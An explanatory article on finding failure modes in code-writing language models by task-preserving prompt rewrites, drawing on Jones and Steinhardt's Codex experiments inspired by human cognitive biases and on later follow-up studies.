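# Finding Failure Modes in Language Models by Rewriting Prompts, and How This Differs from Measuring Cognitive Bias

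## What is a failure mode, and why look for it by rewriting prompts?

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far, then adds one token and repeats. The prompt is the text a person supplies, such as a question, an article to summarise or the first lines of a computer program. A researcher can find out where a model is unreliable by taking a prompt it handles well, changing it by some rule that leaves the task the same, and comparing the outputs. Erik Jones and Jacob Steinhardt, of the University of California, Berkeley, set out this method most clearly in 2022. They took their ideas about what to change from the psychology of human error.

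In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) test Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI introduced in 2021. In one example, they give Codex the start of a Python function called `concatenate`, with a comment asking for all the strings in a list to be joined together, and Codex completes it correctly. They then place an unrelated function above it. The new function's comment says that it sums two numbers, but its body only prints "Hello world". Codex now completes `concatenate` with the line that prints "Hello world".

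The untouched task is the original prompt. The version with the extra function is a task-preserving rewrite, because its correct answer is the same.

Codex's second output is a single wrong answer. A researcher who runs a few hundred prompts and counts the wrong answers gets an error rate, from which a user can learn how often to expect errors but not what they will look like. A failure mode is a kind of error that recurs across many prompts and that someone can describe in words. Here the description might be "copies a line from an unrelated function that stands above the task". With that description, someone can write a new prompt, using a different task and a different unrelated function, and predict what the model will get wrong. One example can't show that such predictions hold, so Jones and Steinhardt repeated the change over a whole set of programming problems.

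### The trouble with open-ended output

Failure modes are easy to spot in some systems. A program that reads handwritten digits has only ten possible answers, so its developers can make a table, called a confusion matrix, with the true digit in the rows and the program's answer in the columns. If the cell for sevens read as ones has an unusually high count, they have found a failure mode.

Nobody can draw that table for a model that writes programs because, as Jones and Steinhardt point out, any particular output is very rare. For example, a program that wrongly empties a folder might delete the files one at a time or remove the whole folder, using any of several commands and any variable names. Two such programs may share hardly a line, so counting identical outputs would miss that they make the same mistake.

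The kind of mistake matters because some mistakes do far more harm than others. Jones and Steinhardt compare code that does not compile, meaning that the computer cannot turn it into a running program, with code that runs and deletes every file in the user's home directory. Code that does not compile produces an error message and wastes a minute. An error rate counts each case as one failure, so two models with the same rate could differ greatly in how much damage they do.

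Rewriting prompts avoids this problem because the researcher chooses which error to look for in advance. The researcher guesses at a failure mode, rewrites the prompt in a way that should provoke it, and decides beforehand which feature of the output, called the failure signature, would reveal it. In the Codex example, the failure signature is the copied line, which a simple text search can find whatever the rest of the program contains.

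### Deciding whether an answer is right

The method needs original prompts whose correct answers are known. Benchmarks provide these. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers, and accuracy is the share of tasks that a model gets right. Jones and Steinhardt drew many of their prompts from HumanEval, a benchmark that Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) released with Codex in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. HumanEval has 164 programming problems. Chen and colleagues wrote them all by hand because Codex had been trained on a large part of the public code on GitHub, which already included solutions to many existing exercises.

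Each problem gives the model the first line of a function and a comment saying what the function should do. In one problem, the function should return the largest number smaller than *n* that divides *n* evenly. Each problem also has a reference solution and an average of 7.7 tests, all hidden from the model. The tests run the model's finished function on particular inputs. For the divisor problem, one test checks that an input of 49 gives 7. Functional accuracy is the share of problems for which the model's function passes every test.

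When code is graded by running tests, any program that works passes, however it is written. The older practice was to measure how similar the code was to a reference solution, but Chen and colleagues found that incorrect programs were often more similar to the reference than correct ones.

A faulty program can pass its tests if none of them exercises the fault. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) describes an extended version of HumanEval with many more tests, on which nearly all the models scored lower. So functional accuracy on the original benchmark somewhat overstates how often models write correct code, for both original and rewritten prompts.

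A model can also fail by chance. If it picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has computed, it can answer a prompt correctly once and wrongly the next time. One problem shown by Chen and colleagues asks for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. A single attempt by Codex passed the tests with a probability of 0.9, so about one attempt in ten failed on the same prompt. Over the whole benchmark, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems when it had one attempt at each, and 70.2% when it had a hundred and any success counted.

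Jones and Steinhardt avoided this by using greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. The same prompt then gives the same output, so if the output changes after a rewrite, the rewrite caused the change. This method loses some detail, because the output may not change when a rewrite makes the right answer slightly less probable but still the most probable one.

This kind of testing, called black-box testing, needs only the prompt and the output. Jones and Steinhardt did not use the models' training data, internal parameters or even the probabilities the models computed. Black-box testing works on commercial models whose makers keep the details private, and a researcher can apply it to a new model on the day it comes out. However, it can establish that Codex copies stray lines without showing what inside Codex makes it do so.

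### Inferring a shortcut from its errors

Psychologists have long worked under much the same restriction, and Jones and Steinhardt modelled their experiments on the work of two of them. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) argued that people make hard estimates using heuristics, mental shortcuts that usually serve well but sometimes mislead. For example, the more sharply people see an object, the nearer they judge it to be, which is sensible because distant things do look less sharp. If people use this shortcut, they should overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them in very clear air, and they do. The direction of the errors depends on a condition that an observer can check, so one can infer the shortcut without seeing inside anyone's head.

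A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a standard of rational judgement. Random mistakes, however large, don't qualify because they have no consistent direction.

A biased answer is stronger evidence that someone used a shortcut than a correct answer is that they did not. In his 2002 Nobel Prize lecture, Kahneman returned to the example of judging distance on a hazy day. He noted that people know when it is hazy and could allow for it, but mostly do not. A biased answer therefore involves both a shortcut and a failure to correct it, so someone who answers correctly may still have used the shortcut and caught the error in time.

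### Four biases and the experiments behind them

**Framing** is a predictable shift in people's choices when the same problem is worded differently. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the 152, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 people saw the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die for certain. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option. Neither choice is wrong in itself, since people differ in how much risk they like to take, so the departure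 from rationality is visible only when the two groups are compared.

That comparison depends on the two wordings meaning the same thing. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that they don't quite, and that this difference produces much of the effect. For example, "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be. In *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, Joe and Leif (2013) reran the experiment with more precise wording and found that the effect survived. Anyone who rewrites a prompt for a language model has to answer the same kind of objection.

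**Anchoring** is the tendency of an estimate to stay too close to its starting point, called the anchor. In the 1974 paper, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect. An anchor can also come from a person's own partial calculation. High-school students who had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median of 2,250, while others who saw the same product written from 1 upwards gave 512, both far below the correct answer of 40,320. Each group probably worked out the first few steps and adjusted too little from there. In a coding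 prompt, an unfinished or faulty solution can be the anchor.

**Availability** is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, asked 152 people whether each of the letters K, L, N, R and V appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter. But words that begin with K are much easier to think of than words with K as the third letter, and 105 of the 152 people said that most of the five letters appear more often in first place. The median estimate was that the letters appear twice as often in first place as in third.

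**Attribute substitution** is answering an easier, related question in place of a hard one, usually without noticing. In an experiment Kahneman describes in his Nobel lecture, people read a sketch of Tom W., an invented graduate student who loves order and neat systems and has little sympathy for others. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. A second estimated the relative size of the fields. A third, made up of psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them.

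The experimenters had written the sketch to suit the less popular fields, and they gave the third group good reason to distrust it. The sensible choice was therefore to bet on the large fields, which would have made the likelihood rankings run opposite to the resemblance rankings. Instead the two agreed almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97. The third group had answered a question about probability by judging resemblance. This conclusion is convincing because the first group was explicitly asked to judge resemblance, and its rankings were nearly the same.

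The four are not entirely separate. By Kahneman's later definition, availability is a case of attribute substitution, because people judge how frequent something is by how easily they recall it. Anchoring does not fit the definition, because an anchor suggests a value for the quantity being judged and does not replace it with another quantity.

The first three findings have held up fairly well in people. FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated experiments, lists four replications, all successful. FORRT's *Availability* lists one, also successful, with about 2,900 participants. *Robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* cites a replication of anchoring on factual questions across 36 samples, in which the effect was stronger than in the original study. The explanations are less settled, and psychologists have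 disputed whether ease of recall explains the result of the letter experiment.

### From human biases to model failures

Jones and Steinhardt used all four biases as sources of hypotheses, but adapted them loosely. They took from framing the general idea that features of a question that shouldn't matter can affect the answer. The disease problem only describes the same facts in two ways, whereas the Codex rewrite adds an entire function unrelated to the task.

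The looseness does no harm, because the bias is used only to suggest where a model might fail. The experiment then measures whether the model does fail there, not whether it has the bias. Measuring the bias itself requires matched prompts and a score for how far the answers move in the direction the bias predicts. A rewrite could expose a real weakness in a model even if the bias that inspired it turned out not to exist in people.

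Jones and Steinhardt treat people as a reference system, meaning one similar enough to a language model to be a useful source of ideas. They suggest that evolution or complex systems might also be reference systems. They expect some model errors to have no counterpart in any known system. Researchers would have to describe those errors by starting from the model itself.

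## How is a rewriting experiment built?

Jones and Steinhardt follow the same four steps in all their experiments on code. They state a suspected failure, such as writing an answer entirely from irrelevant material in the prompt. They then design a rewrite that should trigger the failure without changing the task, compare the model's accuracy on the original and rewritten prompts, and search the outputs for the pattern that the failure would produce.

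The comparison and the search each produce a number:

Accuracy drop = accuracy on the original prompts − accuracy on the rewrites

Signature rise = signature rate on the rewrites − signature rate on the original prompts

The signature rate is the percentage of outputs that contain the failure signature, so both results are in percentage points. The two subtractions use opposite orders so that both results are positive if the suspicion is right.

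The accuracy drop measures how much harm the rewrite does. A rewrite that merely made the prompt confusing would lower accuracy too, so the experiment must also measure the signature rise.

### Adding an irrelevant function

To rewrite a HumanEval problem, Jones and Steinhardt picked another HumanEval prompt at random, gave it a one-line body, which they call the framing line, and placed the resulting function above the original problem. For example, the divisors problem might come after a function whose comment describes a check for numbers that are close together but whose body is only `pass`. The original problem keeps its wording and hidden tests.

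The experiment used five framing lines, all in Python. Programmers often use `pass`, which does nothing, or `raise NotImplementedError`, which stops the program with an error, to fill a gap where they have yet to write the code. `assert False` also stops the program with an error, `return False` gives the answer "False" whatever the input, and `print("Hello world!")` displays a greeting. The failure signature is the framing line, word for word.

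Jones and Steinhardt tested two models, both with greedy decoding. One was the "davinci-001" version of Codex. OpenAI had not published its size, but the researchers thought it probably had about 12 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The other was CodeGen, a 6.2-billion-parameter model from the software company Salesforce. Anyone can download CodeGen and repeat that half of the experiment. The Codex half is harder to repeat because OpenAI planned to withdraw the model in March 2023, according to a company notice that a user copied into the OpenAI forum thread *Who is still using Codex?*

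On the original prompts, Codex solved 32.9% of the problems and CodeGen solved 25.6%. The table shows their results after the rewrite and the accuracy drop and signature rise, both calculated from the published figures.

| Framing line | Model | Accuracy after rewrite (%) | Accuracy drop (points) | Signature rate, original (%) | Signature rate, rewrite (%) | Signature rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
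| `raise NotImplementedError` | Codex | 2.4 | 30.5 | 1.4 | 91.7 | 90.3 |
| | CodeGen | 1.5 | 24.1 | 0.0 | 79.3 | 79.3 |
| `pass` | Codex | 3.0 | 29.9 | 9.7 | 92.7 | 83.0 |
| | CodeGen | 2.1 | 23.5 | 0.0 | 78.7 | 78.7 |
| `assert False` | Codex | 3.3 | 29.6 | 0.0 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| | CodeGen | 4.2 | 21.4 | 0.1 | 72.6 | 72.5 |
| `return False` | Codex | 4.9 | 28.0 | 11.5 | 65.6 | 54.1 |
| | CodeGen | 3.6 | 22.0 | 0.0 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
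| `print("Hello world!")` | Codex | 10.6 | 22.3 | 0.0 | 62.2 | 62.2 |
| | CodeGen | 11.0 | 14.6 | 0.0 | 58.2 | 58.2 |

Averaged over the five lines, 81% of Codex's outputs contained the framing line after the rewrite, compared with 4.5% before. For CodeGen, the average rose from 0.0% to 70.7%. The models even copied `return False` into functions whose first line declares a different type of answer, such as a whole number.

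The signature rate rose by much more than accuracy fell. Codex was already failing two-thirds of the problems, so its accuracy could fall by at most about 33 percentage points. On many of the problems it was already failing, it now failed by copying the framing line, which raised the signature rate without changing accuracy.

The copying and the errors mostly occurred in the same outputs. With `raise NotImplementedError`, 91.7% of Codex's outputs contained the line and only 2.4% were correct, so at least 89.3% were wrong and contained the line, even if every correct output contained it too. Copying and errors coincided less often with the greeting, where at least 27.2% of the outputs were wrong but didn't contain the framing line. Some of these were presumably ordinary mistakes that Codex also makes on the original prompts.

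### Why the signature needs its own baseline

A model can write a framing line without copying it from the prompt. In OpenAI's *HumanEval*, the first problem asks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The reference solution compares every pair and, if it finds none close enough, ends with `return False`. Codex wrote that line in 11.5% of its outputs on the original prompts and 65.6% after the rewrite, so the rise of 54.1 points is a fairer measure of the rewrite's effect than the 65.6% alone.

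CodeGen's baseline of 0.0% on the same line is surprisingly low for a model that solved a quarter of these problems. But the conclusion doesn't depend on it, because CodeGen's signature rate would still have risen by 53.1 points if it had the same baseline as Codex.

Codex also wrote `pass` in 9.7% of its outputs on the original prompts. Some newer models produce similar placeholders. *Solution or Skeleton?* (Zhang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) tested 24 openly available models on HumanEval. Of the 21 whose outputs could be compared, 11 began at least a tenth of their functions with a placeholder comment such as "Your code here". Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small coding model, did so on 34.8% of the problems. If a rewrite produced placeholders in 40% of that model's outputs, it would have raised the rate by only about 5 percentage points. Because the baseline rate varies so much between models, a researcher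 has to measure it for each model as well as for each framing line.

### Separating the extra function from its contents

The irrelevant-function rewrite puts another function above the task and gives that function a useless body, so comparing the rewrite with the original prompt can't show how much each change contributes to the accuracy drop.

Zhang and colleagues separated the two by adding a control in which the same function appeared above the task but with a working body. They then counted how often a model put off the work by starting its answer with a placeholder comment or a line such as `pass`. With an unfinished function above the task, 20 of the 24 models did this on at least 96% of the problems. With the working function, all but one did so on at most 7.9%. The unfinished body therefore caused the models to leave their own functions unfinished.

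The finished function also caused some failures. Counting each model's attempt at a problem separately, it fixed 78 attempts in which the model had originally written a placeholder, but broke 246 in which the model had not. Having another function in the prompt may therefore account for part of the accuracy drop in the Codex experiment. It would not explain the signature rise, because the models rarely write placeholders after a finished function.

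Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the models were copying the placeholder above or leaving functions unfinished because the file looked like a set of programming exercises, where blank functions are normal. In the second case, the models would often have chosen a different placeholder. Across five kinds of unfinished function body, the median model repeated the exact line above on 93% to 98% of the problems and used a different placeholder on at most 0.2%.

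Resemblance to an exercise does have an effect when there is nothing to copy. In another test, the researchers replaced the extra function with a short comment at the top of the file. The median model left 61.8% of the functions unfinished when the comment suggested homework, against 18.2% when it suggested a file of model answers. A signature that accepted any placeholder would count this kind of failure together with copying, but searching for the exact line distinguishes them fairly well.

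Leaving a function blank is sometimes a natural way to continue a file. Jones and Steinhardt suggest that, on GitHub, a function may be more likely to contain only `pass` if the one before it does. Zhang and colleagues found such a pattern in a sample of 10,000 Python files. A function with a descriptive comment was unfinished 12.6% of the time if its file contained another unfinished function, and 0.4% of the time otherwise. When the researchers gave the models the text of real files with an unfinished function above the task, the median model left 34.5% of the functions unfinished, compared with 34.3% for the programmers who wrote the files. The results may be this close partly because the models remembered the files, many of which they had probably seen in training.

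When an unfinished function was placed above the task, the rate at which models wrongly left out a function body that the programmer had written rose from 0.5% to 7.1%. Imitating unfinished code, however well, does not help a user who wants a working function. Jones and Steinhardt argue that such tests are informative whichever behaviour one calls correct, because a user needs to know what the model will do.

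The failure also depends on how people use the model. Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to three chat models and let them answer freely instead of making them continue the file. All three models always finished the requested function, and in over 90% of their answers they also filled in the extra one.

### Reading the two numbers together

The accuracy drop and the signature rise can occur together or separately, and the conclusion differs in each case.

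| | Signature rate rises | Signature rate does not rise |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy drops** | Evidence for the suspected failure mode: the model does worse, and its outputs change in the predicted way. | The rewrite causes errors, but there is no evidence that the suspected failure explains them. |
| **Accuracy does not drop** | The rewrite affects what the model writes, with no overall loss of correct answers. | No evidence of the suspected failure under this rewrite. Another rewrite might still trigger it. |

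Both models show a drop and a rise with all five framing lines, and chance is unlikely to explain differences this large. With smaller differences, a researcher needs a statistical test before deciding which cell applies.

When accuracy drops but the signature rate stays flat, the hypothesis may be wrong, or the search may be too narrow. For example, a search for an exact line misses a copy with one variable renamed. A researcher can check for such misses by reading a sample of outputs. Zhang and colleagues searched for many kinds of placeholder, and had one person and two language models label 213 different opening lines. The search matched the majority label on 209 of them and found 77 of the 80 that put off the work.

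Signs that a rewritten prompt has influenced a model's outputs are easy to overlook when accuracy doesn't drop. In one of their anchoring experiments, Jones and Steinhardt put a faulty solution above the task, and Codex solved 34.1% of the problems, slightly more than the 32.9% it solved without one. Yet 7.9% of its outputs contained a print statement from the faulty solution, and none of those outputs passed the tests. Either Codex would have failed these problems anyway, or it gained at least as many correct answers on other problems as it lost on these. Jones and Steinhardt don't report how often Codex wrote the print statement without the faulty solution, so the size of the increase is unknown, though Codex would probably seldom write that exact line unprompted.

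### Where the hypotheses come from

The procedure can test a suspicion, but someone has to think of one first. Jones and Steinhardt used people as their reference system.

In other work, Steinhardt gives humans much less weight as a guide. In *Anchor Weights for ML* (2022), he rated how much he would rely on various comparisons, which he calls "anchors" (unrelated to the anchoring bias), when predicting what future machine-learning systems will be like. Current machine-learning systems got a weight of 4, complex systems 3, thought experiments 2, evolution 0.5 and humans 0.3. He gives broad classes of system much more weight than single examples such as humans. One reader objected that such weights are hard to assign without a more specific question, since future systems will probably resemble humans in some respects and differ in others. That seems right, and it helps explain why the low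 weight for humans doesn't count against the Codex experiments. Steinhardt was predicting what future systems will be like in general, while the experiments required only a few ideas worth testing.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Embers of Autoregression* that tests designed for humans are likely to reveal what models and humans have in common, and to miss weaknesses that only models have. They instead based their hypotheses on how models learn, which is mainly by predicting the next word of text from the internet. They reasoned that a model trained this way should do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability shouldn't matter.

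Decoding a shift cipher is such a task. Each letter of the message has moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the decoder moves it back, whatever the message is. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13% when it was an improbable one. For one message with the unusual shift of 12 letters, the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." GPT-4 instead produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is fluent English but has little to do with the message.

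The effect persisted in o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. According to *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), o1 decoded 47% of the least probable messages and 92% of the most probable. It also tended to use more tokens on the improbable messages, another sign that they were harder for it.

Human psychology and training data can sometimes lead researchers to the same test. Jones and Steinhardt based their availability experiment on how people recall examples, but they tested whether Codex favours programs that are common on GitHub.

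A researcher can search only for a signature that someone has thought of, so wrong outputs that lack it are a good place to look for failures that no reference system would suggest. In an experiment on deleting files, for example, Jones and Steinhardt expected Codex to delete more than it should, and it often did. But when they changed the style of the prompt, Codex more often produced other errors, such as endless strings of import statements (lines that load other people's code into a program).

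## What did the experiments on code models find?

Besides the experiment with irrelevant functions, Jones and Steinhardt ran four others on code. Three were inspired by anchoring, availability and attribute substitution. In the fourth, they looked for programs that delete files the user wanted to keep.

The results given here are for Codex, which OpenAI shut down in March 2023, according to *Deprecations*, its list of withdrawn models. OpenAI has since reused the name for much newer models, such as GPT-5.3-Codex. The accuracy figures are therefore only of historical interest, but the errors are still worth studying because they are unusually easy to trace to something in the prompt.

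### A wrong attempt at the same task

In the anchoring experiment, the extra function above the task is a bad attempt at the same task. Jones and Steinhardt build this anchor function from a HumanEval problem. They copy the function's first line but leave out the comment explaining what it should do. They then add the correct opening lines of the reference solution, followed by two lines that don't help solve the problem. The real problem comes next, with its comment and the same opening lines, and Codex has to write the rest.

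The experiments used two endings for the anchor function. The "print-var" ending loops over the function's inputs and prints each one, so its failure signatures are `for var in` and `print(var)`. The "add-var" ending converts the inputs to text, joins them, stores the result in `tmp` and returns it, so its signature is `return tmp`.

One problem asks for the elements that two lists have in common. The reference solution compares each element of the first list with each element of the second. With a print-var anchor above the task, Codex also went through the first list, but then copied the anchor's loop over both lists and kept an element if either list contained it. Every element of the first list passes that check, so the function returns the whole first list. Most of the code matches the reference solution, and a hurried reader could easily accept it.

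Jones and Steinhardt measured the accuracy drop by comparing these prompts with versions that had the same correct opening lines but no anchor function. The table gives their results, with the drops calculated from the published figures. All columns after the first are in percentages or percentage points.

| Correct lines given | Accuracy, no anchor | Accuracy, print-var | Drop | Outputs with `for var in` | Accuracy, add-var | Drop | Outputs with `return tmp` |
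|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.9 | 34.1 | −1.2 | 12.8 | 32.3 | 0.6 | 7.9 |
| 1 | 47.2 | 29.9 | 17.3 | 60.6 | 33.1 | 14.1 | 29.1 |
| 2 | 51.3 | 36.8 | 14.5 | 47.9 | 39.3 | 12.0 | 29.9 |
| 3 | 57.0 | 46.7 | 10.3 | 43.9 | 46.7 | 10.3 | 26.2 |
| 4 | 60.6 | 46.5 | 14.1 | 32.3 | 38.4 | 22.2 | 35.4 |
| 5 | 64.6 | 51.2 | 13.4 | 31.7 | 41.5 | 23.1 | 37.8 |
| 6 | 66.2 | 46.2 | 20.0 | 35.4 | 36.9 | 29.3 | 44.6 |
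| 7 | 70.9 | 40.0 | 30.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 30.9 | 43.6 |
| 8 | 70.2 | 57.4 | 12.8 | 31.9 | 40.4 | 29.8 | 42.6 |

Neither anchor function does clear harm when the prompt contains no correct lines, but a single correct line produces a drop of 14 to 17 points.

This would happen if Codex tends to continue a repeated passage the way it went the first time. With no correct lines, the prompt ends with the comment describing the task, which the anchor function lacks. With one or more, the prompt ends with a line that also appears in the anchor function, just above the wrong ending, so Codex would write that ending next.

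Jones and Steinhardt checked whether Codex was copying the whole anchor function. With one correct line, it often did, and 39.4% of the outputs in the print-var experiment were exact copies. With two or more, at most 20% were exact copies, although `for var in` still appeared in 32% to 48% of the outputs. They see a likeness to human anchoring, since people also move away from an anchor but not far enough. The likeness is real but loose, because a model that starts to repeat a passage and then returns to the task would produce the same mixture without having formed an estimate to adjust.

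The lower rows of the table use fewer problems, because Jones and Steinhardt dropped any problem whose whole solution would have appeared in the prompt. The percentages are consistent with 127 problems when the prompt includes one correct line and 47 when it includes eight. The print-var drop shrinks from 30.9 to 12.8 points between the last two rows, but with so few problems that change is probably mostly noise. The add-var drops are steadier. As Codex receives more of the solution, its accuracy climbs to about 70% without the add-var anchor but stays between 32% and 47% with it.

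A program can contain wrong lines and still pass its tests. With three correct lines, 43.9% of the outputs contained the print-var loop, and about a quarter of those passed every test. Some passing functions contained `print(var)`, because HumanEval's tests check what a function returns, not what it prints. Counting every output that contains the loop as a failure caused by the anchor would therefore exaggerate the harm. `return tmp` is a better sign of failure, because at most 3.1% of the outputs in any row both contained it and passed.

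The top row of the table gives a rough baseline for how often Codex wrote `return tmp`. When the prompt included the anchor function but no correct lines, only 7.9% of the outputs contained `return tmp`, so Codex was probably not writing it much on its own. In the other rows, the share rose to between 26% and 45%, which is too large an increase to be explained by how often Codex would have written the line anyway.

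### Squares of sums and sums of squares

The availability experiment uses one-sentence prompts, such as "Write a function that squares the sum of its inputs". Each combines an operation on two numbers (sum, difference or product) with an operation on one number (square, cube, quadruple or square root). Each of the twelve pairs can go in either order, which can change the result. Given 3 and 4, a function that sums the squares returns 25, while one that squares the sum returns 49.

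Jones and Steinhardt expected Codex to do better when the single-number operation comes first, as in a sum of squares. Programmers write sums of squares, for example to calculate distances or variances, more often than squares of sums. If Codex tends to produce the forms most common in its training data, it should sometimes write the common form when prompted for the rare one.

Codex got 50% of the twelve functions right when the prompt asked for the common order, and 17% when it asked for the reverse. When it made an error, it often used the common order. In the published example, Codex names its function `square_sum`, which suits the request, but returns `x ** 2 + y ** 2`.

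This is the weakest of the code experiments. With twelve pairs, the fall from 50% to 17% amounts to four functions, and the result was weaker on a set of control prompts. Reversing the operations also changes which function the user wants, whereas adding a function above the problem leaves the problem unchanged. The drop therefore shows the effect of word order only if the two orders are otherwise equally hard. They surely are for a person, but this is less certain for a model that failed half of the easier set.

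In five of the twelve pairs, the order of the operations doesn't change the result. Squaring or cubing a product gives the same number as squaring or cubing the inputs before multiplying, and the same is true of square roots when the inputs are positive. Quadrupling a sum or a difference gives the same number as quadrupling the inputs first. A function that uses the "wrong" order for these pairs still returns the right answer, so the evidence for an error that would hurt a user comes from the other seven.

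The proposed cause is also a conjecture, because Jones and Steinhardt did not count how often each form occurs on GitHub. Their example could be explained equally well by the function's name. Codex had just generated the name `square_sum`, which a programmer might well give to a function that sums squares, and it may then have generated a body to match. If so, the error has less to do with how common sums of squares are than with how Codex uses function names, which they studied next.

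### When the name contradicts the request

To test for attribute substitution, Jones and Steinhardt gave Codex prompts in which the function's name conflicted with the requested behavior. A typical prompt asks for a function called `product_plus_2` that sums its inputs. A correct answer keeps the name and returns the sum, but Codex wrote a function that returns the product of the inputs plus 2.

They made 90 prompts of this kind in each of two versions, one with the name in the comment and the other with the name already written as the start of the function. Codex's accuracy was 4.4% in both. It followed the name in 80.0% of outputs when the name was in the comment and in 70.0% when it was in the function's first line. The remaining 15.6% and 25.6% of outputs contained other errors.

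The accuracy drop of 95.6 points is by far the largest in the paper, but part of its size comes from the design. Jones and Steinhardt chose three requests that Codex could already answer (for a sum, a difference and a product), so accuracy started at 100%. On HumanEval, where Codex started at 32.9%, no rewrite could have lowered accuracy by more than 32.9 points. The drop still shows that Codex could write these functions and stopped doing so when the prompt contained a misleading name.

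The true accuracy may be even lower than 4.4%. The names combine three operations with ten numbers, from 0 to 10,000, so there are 30 names and, with three possible requests for each, 90 prompts. That total seems to include prompts where the name matches the request, such as a sum called `sum_plus_0`. There would be three of these, and they could account for most of the correct answers, since 4.4% of 90 is only four.

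In people, attribute substitution means answering an easier question in place of a hard one. Adding two numbers is about as hard as multiplying them and adding 2, so "easier" must mean something else here. Jones and Steinhardt suggest that the name is easier to use as an instruction because it is closer to where Codex starts writing and looks more like code. This is plausible, but they did not test the two features separately, which could be done by moving the description below the name.

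The prompt isn't really ambiguous, because it specifies what the function should do and, separately, what to call it. A programmer who received it might still ask which part was a mistake, and in a real project it might be the description that was out of date. Codex had no way to get clarification. A user with a badly chosen function name would be giving it much the same kind of prompt.

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, tested this more carefully on newer models, including GPT-4o-mini. They removed the descriptions from HumanEval problems and gave each model the start of a working function to finish. In one version, they replaced the names in the code with neutral labels such as `func0` and `var0`. In another, they used names from an unrelated program. The code did the same thing in every version.

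Neutral labels changed accuracy little across four models, from a 4-point drop to a 3-point gain, so the models could manage without informative names. Misleading names did much more harm, lowering accuracy by 11 to 29 points. In one case, the code calculated how far numbers lie from their average, but its names came from a program about odd and even numbers. GPT-3.5 completed the code by counting odd and even numbers.

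Misleading names don't always have a large effect. In a control experiment, Shen and colleagues asked three models for a variable's data type, such as a list or a whole number, when the surrounding lines were enough to determine it. Changing the variable's name changed accuracy by at most about 3 points, and sometimes raised it. This is some evidence that names matter most when the model would otherwise have to work out the code's purpose. It doesn't fully explain the Codex result, where the purpose was stated in plain English one line away.

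### Deleting too many files

Jones and Steinhardt also wanted to know whether they could predict errors that are hard to undo, such as deleting the wrong files.

The researchers asked Codex for a program that searches a folder and deletes every file that imports *all* of the packages on a list. (A package is a collection of ready-made code that programs can import.) If the list is `numpy`, `scipy` and `seaborn`, the program should delete a file that imports all three but keep one that imports only `numpy`. A program that deletes files importing *any* of the three would remove both, and on a data scientist's computer it could delete nearly every program they have written.

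The hypothesis again comes from attribute substitution. To check for all the packages, a program must track several conditions before deleting a file. Checking for any of them is simpler, since the program can delete the file as soon as it finds one match, and checking only for the first package on the list is simpler still. Jones and Steinhardt predicted that Codex would fall back on these simpler checks as the list grew.

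They drew lists of one to six packages from ten popular ones, with ten lists of each length, and sorted the 60 resulting programs by hand. The task had no ready-made tests, and a text search could not reliably distinguish "all" from "any" because each can be written in so many ways. They counted a program as deleting a file even if it removed only part of the contents, such as the import lines, though few programs did this.

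| Packages on the list | Correct (%) | Deletes if the file has the first package (%) | Deletes if the file has any package (%) | Other error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | – | – | 10 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 70 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 0 |

Over all 60 prompts, 61.7% of the programs deleted too much. The rate jumped at three packages, from none of the programs with one or two to 37 of the 40 with three or more.

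The longer lists alone were expected to reduce accuracy somewhat. Chen and colleagues had given Codex descriptions that chained together simple steps, such as "convert the string to lowercase", and found that each extra step cut its success rate by a factor of two to three. They also noticed that Codex could mix up which operation belonged to which variable. The deletion experiment's main contribution is to show the direction of the errors. With three or more packages, every incorrect program deleted too much, although incorrect programs could just as well have crashed or deleted nothing.

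The length of the list may not explain the drop from 90% to 10%, because the wording of the prompt changes at the same point. For two packages, the prompt asked for files that import "both" of them, while for three or more it said "all of". Codex may have handled "both" well and "all of" badly, whatever the number of packages. A prompt asking for files that import "all of" two packages would help to settle this. Among the lists of three or more, where the wording stays the same, accuracy shows no steady decline as the lists get longer, though ten prompts per length is too few to say much.

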